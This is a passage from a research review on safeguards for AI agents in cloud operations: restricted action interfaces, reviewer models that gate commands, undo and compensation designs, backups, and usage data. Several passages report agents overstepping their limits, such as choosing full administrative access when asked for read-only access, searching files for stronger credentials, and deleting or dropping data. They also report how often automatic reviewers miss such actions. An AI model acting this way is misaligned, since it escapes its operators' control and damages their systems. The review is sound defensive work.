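One agent with read-only access diagnoses the fault, and a second writes a plan using the seven actions. A small trusted program checks the plan's permissions, scope and conflicts with other repairs, and gives a reason if it rejects the plan. The planning agent can retry up to three times. A third agent then reviews the accepted plan, and the trusted program carries it out. Each action has a declared way to repeat it, reverse it or compensate for it. An operator must separately authorise anything irreversible through an emergency override.

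This design would stop an agent from dropping a database table or restarting a service outside the permitted group. It would allow the mistaken restart of checkout, because both the action and the service are permitted. Bindschaedler acknowledges that even a reversible action can cause harm before anyone reverses it.

In a simulation with 100 incidents per setup, agents with unrestricted tools caused harm in 77% of incidents. The rate fell to 24% with typed actions and to 4% when the third agent also reviewed the plan. Bindschaedler then injected faults into demonstration applications running on Kubernetes. Agents with unrestricted tools caused harm in 27 of 30 incidents. Agents limited to typed actions caused harm in none of 30, and in none of 60 when the reviewing agent was added. With only 30 incidents, the 95% interval for the harm rate with typed actions alone extends to 12%.

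The size of the improvement may not carry over to current agents. The tested agents used GPT-4, a model from 2023, so the unrestricted agent was a weak baseline by late 2026 standards. The study also defined harm narrowly, counting an action as harmful only if it made response times or error rates more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds. A restart that erased customers' baskets without affecting either measure would count as harmless. The design also depends on good traces. When the system recorded half of the requests, it detected only 46% of the connections between services, and a missing connection can make the permitted group too small for a safe restart.

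### Higher-level interfaces and isolation

*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how the interface affects an agent. The same model attempted the same tasks in an emulated network of about 25 machines that already carried many customers' services.

At the lowest level, the agent had an unrestricted shell. At the next level, it could use only approved configuration commands and could restore a saved snapshot. A third version added a blocklist of specific destructive commands. At the highest level tested, the agent submitted a typed request for a network service, and separate software applied the change, tested it and reversed it if it failed.

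| Task | Raw shell | Approved commands | With blocklist added | Typed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a new service | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 11 of 20 | – |
| Change a live customer's network | 0 of 6 | – | – | 6 of 6 |
| Set up a service during network faults | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

On the live customer's network, the agent had to add two connections, move two and remove one. With the raw shell, it completed about 85% of the task every time but reached the 40-step limit before finishing. With typed requests, it finished in three steps and used about 42,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), compared with 375,000 with the raw shell.

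Six runs per interface are enough to show a difference this large, but not to explain it. The typed interface also came with automatic testing, reversal of failed changes and extensive engineering by the researchers. During network faults, it also helped that the agent didn't need to inspect the broken network before each step. Bracciale and colleagues say the pilot can't separate these effects.

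No run at any interface level broke another customer's service, with or without faults. The researchers attribute this to agents that gave up instead of damaging other customers' services, and to a network that kept each customer's traffic separate. They also give a rule of thumb that if nothing goes wrong in n runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 15% for 20 runs. Their target for a production network is closer to one in 100,000.

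The raw-shell agents in this pilot did no collateral damage, whereas Bindschaedler's unrestricted agents caused harm in 90% of incidents. The two studies define harm differently, but Bindschaedler's services also depended on each other, while the customers in ANI-Gamut were isolated. This fits UnderSpecBench, where agents acted too broadly most often on shared control planes. A team may therefore prevent more collateral damage by putting each product in its own cloud account than by giving its agent a better interface to a shared account.

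### A second model as reviewer

Users expect a general coding agent to run almost any command, so neither a fixed list of actions nor a separate account suits it. Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless, but this gap makes inattention more likely. Differences in attention may explain only part of the gap, because plans also give people more to disagree about.

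In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no review. For most other actions, including shell commands, a fast filter decides whether the action looks suspicious, and the reviewing model reasons at more length only about actions the filter flags. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence it to approve an action. It also doesn't see the commands' output, so if the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent got that name from a query or made it up.

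When the reviewer blocks an action, it sends the agent a reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overreaching ones. With only 52 overreaching actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. All 52 came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes overreaching actions that nobody noticed.

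In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the repository's history.

Anthropic later compared auto mode with people. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

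This is the most direct measurement for approval prompts of d, the catch rate in the review rule. It is far below the 39% of silent defects that participants fixed in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Some caution is reasonable because the testers had no systems of their own at risk, Anthropic sells the product that did better, and clearly dangerous commands are easier for a model to recognise than a sensible restart of the wrong service. But the decline over a session is what we would expect from Bainbridge's argument.

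Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their work or habits. Because all the sessions had been flagged, the percentages don't apply to ordinary sessions.

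Auto mode began as an optional preview. By 12 November 2026, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. That advice depends on careful reviewers, and Anthropic's experiment found few. Engineers may well pay closer attention to a production database than paid testers did to a practice project, but the experiment didn't test this.

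### Independent tests of automatic reviewers

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the reviewer might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when it had too little information about the environment. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested those conditions in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 operations requests in which the goal was clear but the target, scope or risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked.

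Part of the problem was that auto mode allows edits to project files without review, and these made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something. Anthropic exempts such edits on the grounds that users can check them through version control. But when a cleanup tool was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing the files that recorded the system's state. Even among the 160 actions the reviewer did examine, it missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

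Ji and colleagues say that their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their test used deliberately ambiguous requests. The test also dates from April 2026, before Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the environment, so the current version may do better. Ambiguous requests still matter a great deal for operations work, because many requests resemble "checkout is slow, please fix it".

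*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a different weakness: the text of a command may not reveal what it does. In one task, the user asks the agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`. Auto mode allows the command because it is exactly what the user requested, but the script behind it also drops three tables.

The proposed alternative, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records what changes. A model then compares those changes with the user's request. For the migration, the database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes in the copy, and Caper blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

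Wu and colleagues tested both systems on 682 tasks from an existing benchmark and on 102 tasks with the harm hidden inside a tool. On the first set, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper installed in Claude Code. On the second, the harm rates were 62.7% and 6.9%. A setup with no approval had harm rates of 19.7% and 71.6% on the two sets, but it used different software around the agent, so the reviewer alone doesn't explain the gap between it and auto mode. The researchers replaced auto mode's usual reviewing model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and ran each task only once. Of the 682 benchmark tasks, 275 involved planted instructions instead of honest mistakes.

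Showing the reviewer the effects also reduced false alarms. For each hidden-harm task, the researchers made a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. In their own system, a reviewer that read the whole conversation blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without seeing the effects and 1.0% when it saw them.

Caper can do this because the command changes only files in a container, with the network off. A restart in production acts through the control plane, and a team can't try it on the real system and then discard the result. The closest equivalents in cloud operations are a Terraform plan, which predicts changes without making them, and a trial on an isolated copy of a database, as in AWS's preview feature.

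### What limits cost

Every check takes time, and during an outage users wait while it runs. The three agents in Bindschaedler's design spent about 13 seconds on diagnosis, planning and review. Services that receive traffic from outside still recovered about as fast with the agents (73.4 seconds) as when Kubernetes restarted them by itself (75.1 seconds). Other services took about 23 seconds to recover with the agents, but only about 10 with Kubernetes alone. A person who has to wake up and read a prompt will usually take much longer, and damage can build up in the meantime.

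A fixed list of actions can also exclude the right repair. In Takayama's first trial, AWS's agent identified the firewall rule to restore but couldn't restore it. Bracciale and colleagues expect typed interfaces to do worse on tasks their designers didn't anticipate. An emergency override helps, but people will use it when they are under the most pressure and least able to check the agent's reasoning.

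People also remove limits that interrupt them too often. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off altogether. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, but they take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

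The same thing can happen with cloud permissions. An agent fails because its role is too narrow, someone gives it a broader role to finish the job, and nothing later prompts anyone to revoke that role. Agents can also choose overly broad roles themselves. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked the request.

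## Studies of undoing an agent's changes

Some wrong changes will get past both the limits on an agent and the people who approve its commands. The harm they do then depends partly on whether anyone can undo them. Undoing a change is harder in a production system than in a text editor because the system keeps running after the mistake. By the time someone notices a mistake in a shop's system, customers have paid for new orders, the warehouse has shipped parcels and other engineers have made changes of their own. Returning the whole system to its state before the mistake would also erase every order placed since then.

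### Two older designs

Database researchers faced part of this problem in the 1980s. A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. A long transaction can delay many short ones because it locks the data it needs until it finishes. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Each step takes effect immediately, and other users can work between the steps. If the saga can't finish, the database runs compensating transactions to make up for the completed steps.

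For example, placing an order might mean reserving the item, charging the card and booking a courier. If no courier is available, the system refunds the card and then releases the item. It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. This doesn't quite restore the earlier state. The customer's statement shows a charge and a refund, and another shopper may have seen "sold out" and left. Someone also has to write the compensating action for each step in advance, which is hard when an agent composes its own commands.

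Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, wanted operators to be able to recover from unforeseen mistakes. They cited estimates that operator error caused roughly 20% to 50% of system outages. Their prototype for an email service rewinds all stored data to a snapshot from before the mistake, lets the operator repair the system in any way, and then replays what users have done since the snapshot.

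The prototype records what each user asked for, such as deleting a particular message, rather than the resulting change on the disk. Copying the old disk changes back would overwrite the repair. If an operator had set up a spam filter wrongly and it threw away good mail, replay would deliver that mail again through the corrected filter, whereas an ordinary backup would have lost it.

Replay can confuse people who have already seen the old results. For example, a message that a user has read may disappear because the corrected filter rejects it. Brown and Patterson's design detects such conflicts and runs a compensating action written for that application. The problem is more serious for an online shop, because the payment company's records don't rewind with the shop's and replaying an order could charge the card twice.

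The design also needs a program that sits between the users and the service and records every request. This suits email, which has standard protocols, and the prototype could store days or weeks of requests on one disk. Such a program would be much harder to build for a cloud system in which many services with different interfaces share data.

### Which actions can be undone

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes by how much of the earlier state can be recovered.

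| Class | What recovery requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Querying a database |
| Reversible | An action that exactly undoes the first | Setting a flag |
| Compensable | A new action that leaves an acceptable state | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data |

They call the no-effect class "idempotent", but engineers normally use that word for an action that has the same result whether it runs once or several times.

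Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken a compensable or irreversible action, a better model can't make it easier to recover, because better planning can't unsend an email. Teams have to change the tools instead, for example by adding a way to cancel. This follows from the definitions and isn't an empirical finding, but it's useful advice for anyone who expects the next model to solve the problem.

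They also propose rating a task by the share of its available tools that have no effect or are reversible, and claim that a lower share means proportionally more actions with unavoidable negative effects. That holds only if the agent uses all its tools equally often. An operations agent reads far more than it changes, and an irreversible tool matters little if the agent never uses it.

An action's class also depends on the circumstances. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration: someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or other actor already has permission to write that state back, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of changes can meet the first condition without meeting the others.

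Waghmare and Sufi used these ideas to rate 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. About 62% of the tools only read data. They placed 31 of the other 203 (15%) in the class that permits exact restoration and 115 (57%) in the most severe class, which covers sending information to outsiders.

Even these ratings may be too optimistic. Sufi, a co-author, reviewed a sample of 150 tools with suggestions from an AI system, so this was not an independent check. The sample included all 31 tools with the exact-restoration rating, but Sufi gave that rating to only two tools. Of the 148 tools Sufi rated, 75 kept their original rating and 67 received a more severe one. The review shows how much a tool's rating depends on assumptions about who can restore the old state and who has seen the new one. In the earlier paper *Rewind,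 Repair, Replay*, Brown and Patterson also found it hard to separate recoverable changes from unrecoverable ones.

In small experiments with files and databases, Waghmare and Sufi also tested undoing an agent's change after someone else had made another. Restoring a saved copy of a file removed both the agent's edit and a colleague's later work. Merging the versions kept the colleague's work if the two had edited separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. Deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check that compared only those two states would have shown a perfect recovery.

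### Three changes on an undo stack

An undo stack is a list of changes, each stored with the state that came before it. Undo starts with the latest change and works backwards. Suppose an agent tries to speed up checkout with three changes. It increases the number of copies of the checkout service from four to eight, lowers the database's connection limit from 200 to 100 to relieve an apparent overload, and then deletes a storage volume that looks unused. Checkout gets worse, so the harness undoes all three changes.

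| Change | Setting after undo | What undo doesn't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies of checkout become eight | Four copies | Baskets that the extra copies held in memory |
| Connection limit falls from 200 to 100 | 200 connections | Correct order records and lost messages |
| Agent deletes a storage volume | An empty volume with the same name | The data |

The harness can restore the number of copies and the connection limit because both are settings. But the lower limit had already caused damage elsewhere. The database had saved some orders, but checkout timed out before it received the confirmations, so it sent those orders again and the database stored them twice. A full queue also dropped some messages to the warehouse. Raising the limit prevents further duplicates but doesn't remove the existing ones or resend the messages. In Incident-Arena, some agents similarly failed a task because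 they left duplicated records behind after a correct fix.

Someone now has to compare orders with payments, delete the duplicates, refund any double charges and tell the warehouse what it missed. An undo stack can't supply these compensating actions because it contains only the agent's changes, not what the application did as a result.

Undo can use the stack's description of the deleted volume to create another of the same size, but it cannot restore the data. To make the deletion reversible, the harness would have had to copy the data first or move the volume somewhere safe instead of deleting it.

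### Undo as part of a repair

Stratus, one of the agents that Clark and colleagues tested on SREGym, uses undo to try several repairs in turn. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) divide the work among four specialised agents. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. A repair agent makes changes, and an undo agent reverses them if necessary.

The repair agent works in transactions of up to 20 commands. Before each transaction, it records the state of the system, and the harness prevents Stratus's other agents from making changes. As the commands run, Stratus puts each change on a stack together with the earlier state of the resource. It then compares the severity of the failure before and after the transaction. Severity is a weighted sum:

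severity = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × broken service targets + w₃ × unhealthy machines

Stratus treats a complete outage as infinitely severe. If severity is no higher than it was at the start, Stratus keeps the changes. Otherwise, the undo agent undoes the changes on the stack, most recent first, and the repair agent can then try something else.

In one of the paper's examples, the repair agent replaces a service's software with a faulty version. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so Stratus restores the old version and severity returns to 15. In another, the agent moves work off a machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 and then falls to 9, so Stratus keeps the change. If Stratus had checked severity after every command and undone any increase, it would have reversed this repair halfway through.

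Chen and colleagues prove that severity between transactions never exceeds its starting level, because each transaction either ends no worse than it began or is completely undone. The guarantee doesn't apply during a transaction, so customers would still experience the severity of 30 until the undo finished.

The proof also assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. Stratus can keep its own agents from interfering with each other, but it can't stop a colleague from editing the same deployment or a customer from placing an order. To make exact undo more realistic, it rejects any action that has no undo and makes some destructive actions recoverable, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for application data and outside services, and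 that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

Stratus can also keep a bad change if the severity measure doesn't reflect the harm. For example, a restart might clear an alert but erase customers' baskets.

To measure how much undo helps, Chen and colleagues ran Stratus with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab.

| Version of Stratus | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
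| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |

Retrying helped little when each attempt started from the damage left by the last one. The version without undo could also retry and took longer, so this is fairly strong evidence for undo despite the small number of problems. The best other agent in the comparison solved 46.2% of the problems in an average of 223 seconds.

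The gain might be smaller with a stronger model, which would find the right repair sooner. Stratus with GPT-4o retried at least once on more than 80% of the problems, and at least five times on more than 30%. It decided when to stop by checking alerts, user requests and component health, which is close to how repairs were judged in AIOpsLab. A team without such a clear signal of success might benefit less from retrying.

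Stratus also solved nine of ITBench's 18 repair problems, but it solved eight of them only by restarting pods, the shortcut that Clark and colleagues described. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliability and scalability, the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### Finding a way back before acting

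Stratus reverses a change after observing its effects, while *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that looks for a way to recover from an action before the agent takes it. For each tool, a person lists the other tools that could reverse or compensate for its effects, and records how confident they are in each entry. When the agent proposes a tool call, POLAR uses these entries and the current data to build a possible recovery sequence.

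Each step in the sequence gets a score from 0 to 1. For an exact reversal, the score is the person's confidence rating. For a compensating action, the rating is reduced to account for what the action can't recover, such as a cancellation fee. With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.3, for example, the score would be 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63. An irreversible step scores 0. The sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if it is below 0.8. In the checkout example, POLAR would probably allow the change from four copies to eight but would block the deletion of the volume.

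Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service work for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The benchmark scores each task from 0 to 1. For four of the six models, POLAR raised the average score on airline tasks by 0.11 to 0.18, but it improved scores in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. The model that scored best on airline tasks without POLAR dropped from 0.66 to 0.54 on those tasks with it, and from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks.

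These scores measure completed work, not prevented harm, so the lower ones may include some useful refusals. The gate may also have blocked final actions that customers wanted. Operators sometimes need such actions too, such as deleting old data. A recovery sequence might therefore be more useful in an approval prompt than as an automatic veto. An engineer who saw that the system had found no way to undo a deletion would have a good reason to check again what the volume contained. Kang and colleagues compared scores only for the veto, so their results don't show whether this would help a reviewer. They also stress that a written recovery sequence doesn't prove that recovery would work.

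Reversibility ratings did not reduce the number of approval prompts when Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks. Their gate, which prompts for actions that are hard to reverse and for possible data leaks, would have produced 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that separated reading from writing. The result might differ for cloud operations, where many changes are to settings and have an exact inverse.

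### The agent's memory and the outside world

A product that offers to rewind an agent may restore only the agent. A harness can always cut the conversation back to an earlier point, because the conversation is only data, but this doesn't undo anything the agent has already done to the control plane.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the conversation and the files in the agent's working folder to an earlier state. It records a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. When the agent is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint, writes a note about what it has learned, and continues from there. The system puts back deleted files, removes new ones and reverses edits. It can't undo network requests, calls to external services or changes to running programs outside the folder.

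If the agent in the checkout example rewound in this way, the eight copies, the lower connection limit and the missing volume would remain. The restored conversation would no longer include the commands that made these changes, so the agent would have a record of them only if it had mentioned them in its note.

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. They compared it with agents that carried on from where they were, agents that started again with notes from earlier attempts, and agents with a safety reviewer that could block actions. With both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind finished more tasks and met more of the requirements than any alternative. In baseline runs, agents that carried on completed 62.2% of tasks with GPT-5.4 and 33.7% with GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 performed markedly worse with the safety reviewer than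 when it carried on without one.

After every submission, the benchmark reported the first requirement the agents hadn't met. Operators rarely get this kind of feedback. In the checkout example, the memory figure looked healthy after the restart, so without such feedback the agent would have had no reason to rewind.

The note about the failed attempt may matter as much as the checkpoint. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so a restored system would probably have failed again in the same way. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the error. The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out cases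 in which agents recovered and succeeded. A language model also did the analysis. In 59% of the 88 runs with human labels, it placed the start of the error within one step of the one people had marked as decisive. The study reports no such comparison for the model's judgements of whether a restore would have been enough.

The reverse problem occurs when operators restore the system but not the agent's memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can save a procedure from one successful task and later apply it where it no longer fits. For example, an agent that restarted checkout and saw the memory figure fall might save the restart as a successful repair. An engineer could then restore the morning's version of checkout, but the agent would still have the restart saved as the recommended repair for the next incident. The paper surveys 435 works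 and finds that research has focused more on storing and retrieving such information than on correcting or removing it.

### When a reply goes missing

An agent that has lost part of its memory may also repeat completed actions. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, this can happen when current checkpoint systems restore an agent, and the repeated actions can include payments. An agent with its memory intact can make the same mistake after a request times out, because the timeout doesn't show whether the request failed or only the reply was lost.

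*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on each task twice, once normally and once with a fault in which the server made the change but its reply never arrived. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. On tasks they could complete normally, they recovered from the lost reply only 46.7% of the time. When the harness simply retried, up to three times, it duplicated the change in 53.3% of trials.

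The main study used two small open models, but Sah and colleagues found a similar gap between normal work and recovery with commercial models. A better model doesn't remove the basic difficulty, which is that a timeout doesn't show whether the change went through.

The usual protection against duplicate actions is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. If the server receives the same label again, it returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action. Adding keys reduced the share of trials with duplicates only from 53.3% to 45.4%, because most of the servers ignored them. In the three of 12 test workflows where the server supported keys, the agents always recovered and produced no duplicates. Another three workflows had no duplicates because a repeated request set the same value again or a database rule rejected it. In five of the remaining six,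 every retry after a lost reply produced a duplicate.

When an ordinary program retries, it resends exactly the same request, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that a model writes the request anew and may word it differently. If the harness calculates the key from the request's text, a reworded request gets a new key and the server treats it as new work. A harness could avoid this by assigning a key to the intended action before the first attempt and reusing it on every retry.

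In cloud operations, whether an agent can safely repeat a command also depends on the command's form. Repeating "set the checkout service to eight copies" changes nothing, but repeating "add four copies" adds four more than intended. Kubernetes mostly uses the safer form, but creating a server, sending a message or restarting a deployment has a new effect each time.

When repeating a change isn't safe, the agent should first check whether it went through. Sah and colleagues found that such checks made recovery much safer when the server had finished the change and only the reply was missing. But a cloud service may take several minutes to create a resource, so an agent that checks too early could wrongly conclude that nothing happened.

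Recovery is hardest when a fault interrupts a change with several parts. On tasks where this happened, simple retries, idempotency keys on individual calls and a local record of the agent's actions all worked badly. The agent or a person has to find out which parts took effect, then either complete the change or compensate for those parts, as in the saga pattern.

### Backups as the last resort

A team needs a usable backup when no inverse or compensating action can recover lost data, which may be the case after a deletion like the one reported at PocketOS. Backups matter most with general coding agents that use a developer's credentials, because AWS and Microsoft prevent their own operations agents from deleting resources.

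The backup should be in separate storage. A copy on the same volume is lost if the volume is deleted, and a copy in the same cloud account can be deleted by any person or agent with administrator access to that account. Using a second account costs more and takes longer to set up, but it makes one mistaken command much less likely to destroy both the original and the backup.

An agent may need permission to create a backup before a risky change, but it doesn't need permission to delete old backups or shorten how long the company keeps them. Those actions should require separate credentials, stored where the agent can't read them. Leaving these credentials out of the agent's instructions isn't enough, because some agents have searched configuration files and backups for stronger credentials.

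Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. When someone deletes a resource, the system hides or disconnects it but keeps the data for a set period. Stratus does something similar when it moves files to a backup volume. The period has to be longer than the time it takes to notice the loss. Seven days, for example, is too short for a database that the finance team uses only for a monthly report. Longer periods cost more in storage and may conflict with a legal duty to erase personal data.

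A team can rely on a backup only after restoring from it. A backup job can finish without errors and still omit a recently added database or produce encrypted files whose key nobody can find. The team should regularly restore a copy into an isolated system, start the application, compare the data with what it should contain, and record how long it all took. An agent could help with the test, but its report that the restore succeeded needs an independent check, as do its reports about repairs.

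Restoring an old backup still loses whatever happened after it was made. If a shop takes 200 orders an hour, backs up its database at 2 a.m. and loses it at 6 p.m., the backup will be missing 16 hours of orders, or 3,200. Many databases can reduce this loss by keeping a continuous record of changes and reapplying them up to the moment before the deletion. That record must also be kept in separate storage.

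If the damaged database is still running, the team should usually restore the backup as a separate database and copy over only the missing records. Writing the backup over the live database would erase the orders customers have placed since the mistake.

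## Records and surveys of everyday use

Most operations work is routine, such as rolling out a new version, looking into an alert that turns out to be harmless, or raising a limit. Companies that make or run agents keep records of this work, which can show how much freedom people give agents when no researcher has set the task. Unless someone checked the agents' work afterwards, the records don't show how often the agents were right. The company that publishes the figures usually also built the agent, and outsiders rarely see the underlying data.

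### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes two sets of the company's own records from late 2025 and early 2026. The records from Claude Code cover whole sessions but are overwhelmingly about software engineering. The other records come from the API, the service through which customers' own programs call the company's models. They cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic could examine only single tool calls, such as one command or one message, and couldn't link them into sessions.

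Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval prompts in about 20% of their sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving each action. That approach suits code better than live systems, because a wrong edit usually has no effect until someone releases it, whereas a restart may take effect before anyone can interrupt it.

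Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than mistakes, so a higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean that they catch more mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% and reacted to slow, stuck or excessive work in 17%. In another 7%, they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the result.

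Heavy users may also have differed from other users from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it by then. Their departure would raise the share of sessions without prompts among the remaining users, even if nobody's habits had changed.

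Anthropic had Claude rate almost a million tool calls in the API records for risk and autonomy, each on a scale of 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings over groups of similar calls. Claude had no fixed criteria for each level, so the ratings are more useful for comparing groups than for judging any one of them. Deploying fixes to production web applications averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy, while routine checks of system health averaged 1.1 and 8.0. In these two groups, agents had more freedom to monitor systems than to change them, much as in Azure's Review mode.

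Claude judged 0.8% of the calls to be irreversible, for example because they sent an email to a customer. The share of tasks that include an irreversible call could be larger. An agent that makes 30 calls per task would make an irreversible one about once in every four tasks if such calls were spread evenly, which they probably aren't. Claude may also have lacked facts it needed to rate some calls, since the instructions and conversation it read around each call may not show, for example, whether a deleted volume had a backup.

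By the same method, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or an approval step, and 73% involved a person in some way. Anthropic treats these as upper limits on human oversight, because Claude sometimes saw a person's involvement where there was none. People were involved in a smaller share of calls on highly complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%).

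The researchers couldn't read the underlying records for privacy reasons, so they checked Claude's ratings against internal data where they could. They couldn't distinguish production work from tests and suspected that many of the riskiest calls were security evaluations. They also couldn't see what customers' systems did with the model's output, so a call that looked like an unsupervised deployment may have gone to a person for approval first.

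### How much of the use is operations

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports the company's own estimate of how often people use Claude Code for operations. A model classified the transcripts of about 400,000 sessions, from about 235,000 people, into nine kinds of work. The "operating software" category, which covers deploying, configuring, running data pipelines and monitoring, accounted for 17% of all sessions. Its share grew from 14% in October 2025 to 21% in April 2026.

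This is only a rough measure of cloud operations. The category may include work on a developer's own laptop, and because each session gets a single label, a session that builds a feature and then deploys it may count as building. Anthropic checked the labels against automatic records and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. This supports the coding labels but is weaker evidence for the operations label, because the results of operations work are often outside the files. The study also excludes non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity and would include an agent that a program starts when an alert arrives.

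Across all kinds of work, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, including which commands to run. Each user message led to about ten actions on average. Claude therefore chose most of the commands, as in the checkout example, although the proportions could differ for operations alone.

Neither study can establish how reliably the agent handles operations. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if it found evidence such as passing tests, saved code changes or a user confirming the result, but none of these proves that a service was still healthy an hour after a deployment.

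### Agents that diagnose live incidents

Companies that use agents on their own incidents can provide better evidence, because their engineers often establish the cause afterwards. Evidence from production systems is scarce in cloud reliability research generally. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* could grade 1,003 peer-reviewed studies by how they tested their ideas, and only 15.8% of them used production data or a production deployment.

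*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates incidents in Meta's infrastructure. It has assisted in several thousand incidents, several hundred of them severe. The agent only advises, and engineers choose and carry out the repair. All the results come from the company itself.

Meta scores Diviner after an incident by having a language model compare the agent's saved investigation with the cause that responders recorded. Diviner identified the exact cause in 45% of scored cases. Describing the symptoms or naming only the affected component does not count as identifying it. In 60% of cases, Diviner pointed responders usefully towards the right subsystem or type of failure. Meta leaves out incidents without a reliable account of the cause, and these may well be harder than average.

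The other 40% can include both investigations that ended without an answer and investigations that gave a wrong one. An on-call engineer who gets no answer keeps looking, but one who gets a plausible wrong answer may spend the next half hour on it.

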